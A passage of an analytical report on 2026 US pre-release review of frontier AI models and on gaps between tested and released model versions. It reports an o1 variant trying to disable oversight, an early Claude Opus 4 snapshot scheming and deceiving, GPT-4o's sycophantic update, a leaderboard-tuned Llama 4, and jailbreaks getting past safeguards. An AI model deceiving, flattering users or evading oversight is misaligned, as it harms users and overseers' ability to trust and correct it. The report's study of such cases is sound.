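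The access lasts for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. This period is counted back from a date the developer picks, whereas the NRC and the FDA count forward from a submission. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the window opens on 1 September at the earliest. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that opens access on 20 September gives reviewers 11 days and still complies with the order. If it then replaces the model with a new checkpoint on 28 September, reviewers have three days with that version, and the order doesn't require the developer to postpone the release. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review might be too short to identify potential risks.

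The window also closes earlier than many descriptions suggest. Under the order, it ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on the time between that date and general release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) instead describes a process for sharing models 30 days before their public release.

The order has no test for whether a submission is complete and doesn't specify which version of the model the developer must hand over. It provides no grounds for an extension, sets no consequence if time runs out, and doesn't require a verdict. The only decision it mentions is the NSA director's designation of a model as covered, which has no deadline of its own. Officials may have to test a model before they can tell whether it is covered, and the order doesn't make clear whether that testing counts toward the 30 days.

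Some of these gaps exist because the scheme is voluntary. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and section 5 rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. A strict deadline would be odd in a scheme that nobody has to join, and presidents often leave such details to agencies. But a developer that joins has less protection than a company applying to build a wireless tower, which can sue over a late decision.

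### GPT-5.6 from first previews to general release

The release of GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a US review before launch. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around late May | OpenAI starts previewing GPT-5.6 to officials |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order |
| Early June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the model at the White House |
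| 24 June | Altman speaks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 25 June | News breaks that the government has asked for a limited release |
| 26 June | About 20 companies get access |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces the public launch |
| 9 July | General release |

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's harsher account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. Both accounts are hard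 to reconcile with an order that disclaims preclearance, although OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

OpenAI and the government chose the preview customers together, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

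The length of the review depends on which event started the clock:

| Possible start | Days until partners got access | Days until general release |
|---|---|---|
| First previews to officials | About 30 | About 43 |
| Signing of the order | 24 | 37 |
| News of the government's request | 1 | 14 |
| Start of the partner preview | 0 | 13 |

The first row fits surprisingly well with the order's limit of 30 days before partners get access. But OpenAI wrote only that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", which could equally describe slides or working access. The public record doesn't show when a government tester first ran the model or which version it was. No clock formally applied, because the framework was still more than a month away.

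The 13 days after partners got access, a period on which the order sets no limit, held back the public launch. Holmberg, citing Axios, reports that this period ended when the White House cleared the release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. Quartz (2026) also reports that the launch followed the administration's approval. The government has published neither the standard it applied nor what its testers found. De Mooy writes that soon after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

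### What changed during the review

It is unknown whether the model's weights changed between the preview and the general release. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) raised the question two days before the launch, and OpenAI did not reply in time for publication.

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the general release. Both report identical scores for health and for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page). Repeating the tests would probably have produced slightly different numbers, so OpenAI most likely reused the old results. Reusing them would make sense if the weights had not changed, but it doesn't prove that they stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that an outside group tested two earlier checkpoints of Sol, so more than one version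 existed before the preview.

The evidence that the safeguards changed is stronger. While preparing the preview, OpenAI used automated tools to search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. The best one it found succeeded on 10 percent of the cyberattack tasks in its test, and on none after OpenAI added protections. The card gives no date for this work, but officials had been seeing previews for about a month by then, so anyone who tested the safeguards early may have tested a weaker set.

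OpenAI also planned to keep adjusting the safeguards. It judged them sufficient "for the preview period", scheduled two more weeks of human testing, and wanted to use partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. The July card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), instead describes a "more conservative approach", with cyber safeguards for Sol that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. None of this is in the preview card's summary, but the tenfold figure is a comparison with older models, not with the preview, so OpenAI may simply have left it out in June.

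The second card also has new sections on outside attempts to break the safeguards, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the evidence on safeguards therefore became public only on the day of the general release. Outside experts could not have commented on it before the government made its decision.

In August, OpenAI published a separate safety document for updated models that shared the GPT-5.6 name with the July release. It kept the safeguards described in the July card. It is unclear whether the order would require another 30 days for such an update.

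### Three days on sale, nineteen days off

Anthropic's models had no comparable waiting period before launch. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

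The reported cause was a jailbreak discovered by Amazon that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models did. Techopedia reports that researchers could get the same behaviour from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, withdrawing only Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. The government may have worried more about what a stronger model could do once its safeguards failed, but it did not publish a technical case.

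The known change was to the safeguards. Anthropic retrained a classifier, a smaller program that screens requests or answers, and CAISI verified that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, according to Techopedia. None of the accounts mentions new weights. A 99 percent block rate is good, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, Anthropic might notice the attempts and close the account.

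Anthropic also took on duties unrelated to this jailbreak. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Its access to the market thus depended partly on negotiated terms that no rule had set in advance.

This restriction had no review clock. Anthropic had no application pending, officials had no deadline for a decision, and there was no published test for what the company had to do to satisfy them. Drug companies have more certainty when the FDA puts a clinical trial on hold, because the agency must give its reasons and has a deadline for responding to the company's fixes. The restriction lasted only 19 days, which is quick by most regulators' standards, but neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known on 12 June how long it would last. De Mooy points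 out that businesses relying on the models learned without warning that a government decision could switch the models off.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later the framework was still not public.

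Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, though no law authorises the process. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the suit's phrase "secret de facto regulatory regime". More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for the text to be published, in a letter that Gold (2026) describes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

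On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement it had struck with the group in September. Its letter and the attached index are the best public evidence of what exists, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
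| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers on cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it reviewed.

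The index does show that officials were clearing individual partners from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began, and were still doing so seven weeks after the framework was final. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy. The framework is seven pages long, which is enough to define a start date and a limit on extensions, but we don't know whether it does.

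The review's coverage is also uncertain. Allen describes it as applying to certain models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If that is right, the review may leave out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists coverage among the matters still unresolved in October and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

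### The case for secrecy and flexibility

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks US agencies know how to detect. The government says it drew the partner lists from confidential customer lists. Publishing the partner lists would expose business relationships and show hackers which companies hold a powerful model that others can't yet use. De Mooy, a critic of the process, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

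Flexibility has advantages too. The public got GPT-5.6 only 13 days after the partners did, and a fixed review period might have delayed the release longer. Officials also had little experience with such reviews on which to base rules. A formal clock can also push work into the period before it starts, as seems to happen at the NRC, so a precise rule might not have shortened the whole process.

Informal treatment depends on access to officials. Altman could discuss his model with the commerce secretary two days before launch, which a small company probably could not do. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy itself favours large firms, because they have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who describes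 an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". A company that suspects unfair treatment has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the clock than for the tests. Export controls have long combined published thresholds with classified methods of assessment. An exporter could tell from the length of an encryption key whether it needed permission, without learning how the government breaks codes. The government could similarly announce that the 30 days start when reviewers get working access to a release candidate, that a new checkpoint adds a set number of days, and that only a named official may grant an extension. Developers could then plan their launches, and attackers would learn almost nothing useful.

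## Documented differences between tested and released AI models

Several models before GPT-5.6 are better documented, because the developer or an outside tester stated which version the tests covered. In most cases, the developer continued post-training after the testers received their copy.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning" model, on 5 December 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. o1 followed a preliminary version called o1-preview. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for dangerous capabilities with safeguards in place. OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on a version of o1 that it did not release.

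OpenAI lists two checkpoints in the current version of the system card. It used a near-final checkpoint for the dangerous-capability tests and for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. It used the release checkpoint for its other safety tests, such as those on refusals, jailbreaks and invented facts.

OpenAI said it had improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a requested format after the near-final checkpoint. It described these changes as incremental, noted that the base model (the result of pretraining) was the same, and concluded that the earlier results still applied. OpenAI reported running each group of tests on only one of the two checkpoints, so readers cannot check that conclusion by comparing scores.

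The conclusion is weakest for the hacking tests. OpenAI gave the model puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The near-final o1 solved fewer of them than o1-preview had:

| Level of puzzle | o1-preview | o1, near-final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| University | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

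OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. But OpenAI improved o1's instruction following, among other things, before release, so the released model may well have been better at hacking than the scores published under its name suggest. A new test would probably not have changed OpenAI's "low" rating for cybersecurity, since o1-preview had higher scores and received the same rating. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI leaves readers to work it out themselves.

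OpenAI added the list of checkpoints to the card on 19 December, two weeks after the launch. The original card had a general warning that scores for the model in production might vary slightly, and one line in the chapter on dangerous capabilities described the tested model as "near-final". OpenAI had already launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and according to a footnote, the card does not cover that version.

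Even the corrected card is not fully consistent. OpenAI wrote that it had tested chain-of-thought safety on the release checkpoint, but its deception test, which flagged 0.17 percent of "o1's responses", used about 100,000 answers from o1-preview.

### How outsiders read the o1 card

Within days, Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, pointed out that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that the company had rounded the weights too far or cut the model's thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not been run on the release version, which he said should be better. He was not sure why the company hadn't communicated this more clearly.

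Mowshowitz included the exchange in a long critique, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He argued that OpenAI had tested a weaker version of o1 and published the results under the stronger version's name, which defeated the card's purpose of checking a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. He also objected that the card had no results for o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI offered alongside o1. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the released models and had no substantive answer two days later.

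Mowshowitz was right about the dangerous-capability tests, but he assumed that OpenAI had run the refusal and jailbreak tests on an old checkpoint, which OpenAI's later list contradicts. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although the card described METR's version as an earlier checkpoint. The card was unclear enough that an experienced reader who spent hours on it made mistakes in both directions.

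METR's results show why it matters which version is tested. With software adapted to the model, o1 did about as well on METR's tasks as people who had two hours for each attempt. But METR judged that roughly 70 percent of the model's failures were probably spurious, for example because it used its tools incorrectly. METR did not regard the result as a good upper limit on what o1 could do.

The US and UK AI safety institutes, as they were then called, tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that had problems with calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. In their joint report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. The report came out 13 days after the launch, though OpenAI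 had seen the findings beforehand.

In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best other model. But on the UK institute's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best other model. We can't tell how much of the software engineering gap came from the faults in the version tested.

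METR, the institutes and OpenAI all tested a version of o1 that had difficulty with tools, formats or instructions. OpenAI then trained the model further on formats and instructions, which suggests that the tests underestimated the released model's abilities. The size of any underestimate is unclear because these groups did not publish results from the same tests on the release checkpoint.

### o3-mini and GPT-4.5

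OpenAI was much clearer about the tested versions of its next reasoning model, o3-mini, which it released on 31 January 2025. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), it used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and for two tests in which people judged how persuasive the model was. It ran all the other tests on the launched model.

These choices make practical sense because an automated test can run again overnight on a new checkpoint, whereas a test with human participants takes weeks to repeat. For example, the security company Gray Swan opened the near-final o3-mini to public jailbreak attempts on 4 January, 27 days before the launch. Users succeeded in 3.6 percent of attempts, compared with 1.9 percent for o1. OpenAI gave much the same reason as before for relying on the older results, saying that the later changes were small and the base model had not changed. This time, though,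 the automated dangerous-capability tests were run on the launched model.

The o3-mini card also shows that a model's published scores can become outdated after release. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further since the o1 card without changing the product name, and the model's score on one test of resisting users' tricks had risen from 0.33 to 0.62.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Only the outside testers are known to have relied on an earlier version of the model. METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release. OpenAI (2025) reported that it ran automated dangerous-capability tests throughout training and a final round on the launched model.

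OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results and helped it interpret them. METR's quick experiments placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's figures. This gives some reassurance that the two versions were similar, but METR had only a week and relied on OpenAI for the comparison. Access to the final checkpoint would not have solved everything, because METR cautioned that testing a model only after training has finished lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety. It suggested also testing during development and checking whether a model deliberately underperforms.

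### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) brought the practice of testing checkpoints to a wider public on 11 April 2025. The newspaper reported that OpenAI gave testers days for work that had once taken months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change reckless.

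The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises what the report said about testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automated tests had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

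OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini had already disclosed the use of checkpoints. The newspaper added the shorter schedule and the criticism from insiders, relying on unnamed sources for both. The description "nearly identical" also seems to conflict with Roon's statement that the released o1 should be better than the version behind some of its scores. Both could be true, since a small change to the weights might fix a formatting fault that had spoiled many answers. In that case, though, similar weights would give a regulator little evidence of similar results.

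The claim about days did not hold for every tester of o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April together with o4-mini. OpenAI's system card for the two models gives 15 days for METR's work, and METR gives three weeks. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of statements from system cards and testers' reports. Its compiler, miclchen, used an AI model to make it and checked only samples, so some details may be wrong.

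The Financial Times also reported a larger gap between the tested and released models. OpenAI had promised to look for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning its models, which means training a copy further on specialist material, such as biology, to see how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. According to the report, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. If that is right, the results came from a different model altogether, rather than an earlier checkpoint of the new one. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed standard for such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

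### Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4

The tested version of o1 probably looked less capable than the released one. An early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looked more dangerous than the model released in May 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested the snapshot and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often.

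Anthropic published this advice in the system card at launch. It explained that the snapshot had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt and that later training had largely fixed the problem. It also reported its own tests of later versions. This was unusually open, since the company could have left out an embarrassing result on a model it never sold. Still, although the snapshot had been tested independently, outside readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's evidence that the released version was better.

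Apollo had also tested o1 for scheming. When Apollo strongly instructed o1 to pursue a goal, and o1 found that its overseers would shut it down for doing so, it tried to switch off the oversight in 5 percent of cases. According to OpenAI's later list of checkpoints, the external red teaming used the near-final version, so this finding does not strictly describe the released model.

The case of Meta's Llama 4 concerned a public ranking rather than a safety test. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on the site. The score came from an experimental chat version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. After complaints, LMArena added the released version, which ranked around 32nd.

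Meta had mentioned the experimental version only briefly in its launch material. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Anyone who downloaded the weights could check the difference, which is not possible with a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### When the differences became public

The cases from 2024 and 2025 differ in how early and how clearly the public learned about them:

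| Disclosure | Case |
|---|---|
| At launch | The two checkpoints of o3-mini |
| At launch | METR's earlier checkpoints of o1 and GPT-4.5 |
| At launch | Apollo's early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 |
| Later, after a brief mention at launch | Which o1 tests used the near-final checkpoint |
| Later, after a brief mention at launch | How far the ranked version of Llama 4 differed from the released one |
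| Alleged | Too little time for testers at OpenAI, and fine-tuning tests only on older models |

None of these cases shows that a developer meant to mislead anyone. Llama 4 is the most suspicious because Meta benefited from the higher ranking, but Meta named the experimental version when it announced the score. The o1 mix-up made OpenAI's product look worse than it was, which would not help sell it, but it also made the model look less dangerous, and OpenAI needed a low enough risk rating to launch. Haste seems the most likely explanation. Roon said that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more system cards, and testing a model takes time, during which its developers keep improving it.

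### Practice in 2026

Outside testers still often work on pre-release versions. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ten days before the release. Apollo decided against a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests.

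The tested and released systems can also differ in their safeguards, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak, but the institute could not verify that this configuration worked.

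Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the new safeguards might well be robust. That seems fair, because the institute's test usefully led to a repair, but nobody independent of the company confirmed the repair. A review clock that stops when the tester reports a fault would also leave the repair without independent confirmation.

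METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June, when the partner preview began. The report therefore can't cover anything OpenAI changed in the 13 days before the general release.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is fairly precise about the configuration behind each result. The company tested harmful requests and jailbreaks without the system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves, and left the protections for under-18s on when testing those protections. But the sections reporting these tests do not name a checkpoint, unlike the cards for o1 and o3-mini.

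OpenAI has kept a log of changes to the Astra card. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, it corrected the scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests. It also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether the model respects limits on what it may do, and added Astra's results on the new versions. With the log, readers can tell a corrected measurement from a change to the model, whereas the o1 card had only a footnote for this purpose.

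To interpret some of Astra's published scores, a reader would need to know the test settings as well as the checkpoint. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a note in the launch announcement that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. A customer who uses a lower setting may get worse answers from the same weights. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI had run its tests. Some experts also wondered whether the company had rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improved, but the article does not establish that it did.

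METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 also predate the launch, by almost seven weeks. Anthropic deals with this problem internally by judging risk on the release candidates, but outsiders can't learn from that how METR's snapshot differed from the released model.

| Model, 2026 | What is public about the version tested | What is public about tests of the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo had two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before launch | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
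| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI reported a check of the final safeguards, which the UK institute could not verify |
| GPT-5.6 | An outside group had two earlier checkpoints of Sol | The June and July cards give identical scores on some tests, so OpenAI probably did not repeat them |
| GPT-6 Astra | The main safety tests come with their safeguard settings but no checkpoint name | OpenAI ran new automated attacks and retested old jailbreaks, without naming a checkpoint |
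| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations date from 23 September | Anthropic's general practice is to judge risk on release candidates |

METR has partly adapted to differences between tested and released models. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR explained that it focuses on setting an upper limit on the risk from further development beyond the model it studied, by extrapolating the trend in capabilities. Such a limit can still hold after a few more weeks of training, but only if the trend continues. Because it is based on what a model can do, it provides little evidence about whether a particular filter works.

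OpenAI has also changed how it handles updates after launch. In December 2024 it left the improved o1 out of the existing card. When it updated two other members of the GPT-6 family in October 2026, it published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, health and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a full card for the next version of Astra and also covers dangerous capabilities. New products built on unchanged models get less documentation. On 29 September, when OpenAI launched "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, it added an appendix to the Astra card.

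## When test results for one version hold for another

Tests on version A of a model support a claim about version B only if the changes between them cannot move the tested property past the relevant threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts a model if at most 3 percent of a standard set of jailbreak attempts succeed, and 1 percent succeed against version A. A's result also supports accepting B if the developer can show that its later changes added no more than two percentage points. If 2.9 percent succeed against A, almost any change could push B over the limit, and it would be simpler to test B.

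The argument therefore requires both a test result for A and a limit on how much the changes could have affected it. OpenAI called the last changes to o1 incremental and supplied results for the earlier version, but it didn't estimate how much the scores could have moved.

### Capability and behaviour

For a dangerous capability, reviewers want an upper bound on skill that the released model almost certainly doesn't exceed. It does no harm if B is less capable than A, but it matters a lot if A did badly because of a fault that the developer later fixed. For behaviour, reviewers can't safely ignore a change in either direction. Further training can make a model refuse more or fewer requests, so a refusal rate measured on A could be too high or too low for B.

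Capability scores can change a lot between a preview and the released model, as OpenAI's o3 shows. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy and AI models found hard. The preview solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

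These settings are not equivalent, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a change in weights alone. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less computing for each answer and extra training for chat and other products. The preview had also been trained on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

The o3 preview's score would have given a safety reviewer a cautious upper bound on how well the released model could solve this kind of puzzle, but it would have led a customer to expect too much. The o1 preview's score probably understated what the released o1 could do. The o3 preview also handled only text, while the released model accepted images, so no preview score could have set an upper bound on what the released model could do with a photograph.

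### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of earlier chats, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ten changes can form 1,023 combinations, too many for a developer to test, but it can test the one it plans to release.

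OpenAI did test the combined version. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company released it. The failure was therefore partly due to missing tests, which comparing checkpoints would not have fixed. The episode still shows how much a round of post-training can change a model's behaviour under the same product name. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

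The company reduced the effect with a new system prompt on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. A review that covered only major launches would have missed the episode.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Results can also change when the developer has not trained the model further. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced this to three faults in the systems that run the model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted some output. The third was a compiler error that disrupted how Google's chips picked the most likely next fragments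 of text.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adaptations, as snowan notes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. The routing fault began on 5 August. FAUN.dev dates the first fix to 4 September, but it did not reach Google's cloud service until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. For two weeks, then, whether Claude worked properly could depend on where the customer had bought access.

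The complaints were about quality, so they are not evidence that the faults made Claude less safe. But a reviewer who had identified the exact weights on 4 August would have had no warning of the faults. The argument that test results carry over has to cover the serving software too, and repeating a short set of tests on each platform would support it with little extra work.

### Light fine-tuning

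Researchers have measured the effects of small changes more directly on open models. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for checking and repairing safety after fine-tuning, reports tests on four small chat models that were trained briefly on harmless material. Of the 16 resulting versions, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than the original models, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points for the training subjects common to all four models.

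| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

The same kind of training on programming barely affected one model but removed most of another's refusals. Nobody could have predicted this from the subject of the training, so the developers recommend measuring each version before use.

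A general safety test can also miss changes that a more specific test detects. In a separate trial, the researchers trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on a general safety test fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, but on questions about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 67 to 96 percent.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful answers generally increased in the first two passes through the training data and then declined. Two of the four models ended about as safe as they began, and one ended safer. Some apparent changes came from the automatic judge. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful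 request with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), found surprising variation after trivial changes to the training set-up.

The models were small, and the researchers mostly trained them without any safety examples. A large developer presumably takes more care in its final weeks of training, so a 64-point fall would be a poor guess for a frontier model. But the studies give reason to doubt that a brief, harmless change must have a small effect.

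### Lower numerical precision

Rounding a model's weights can change refusals too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer that checked only quality would probably have released these versions.

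Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause in three small models. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45 percent for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, it gave harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

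Kaya then altered the weights by the same amount in random patterns. The effects averaged close to zero, so the shift in refusals came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, not the size of the change to the weights. When the errors were half as large, Llama's general performance (measured by the probability it gave to the original version's answers) hardly changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often. A developer can't show that two versions are equally safe just by showing that their weights are close.

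The two studies got different results for copies made with a method called AWQ. Kadadekar found that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya found no significant shift in an AWQ copy of what appears to be the same model. The studies used different prompts, and their copies may have had different rounding errors. Both found little net change at 8 bits, which suggests that some changes in precision are much safer than others.

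### Testing without safeguards

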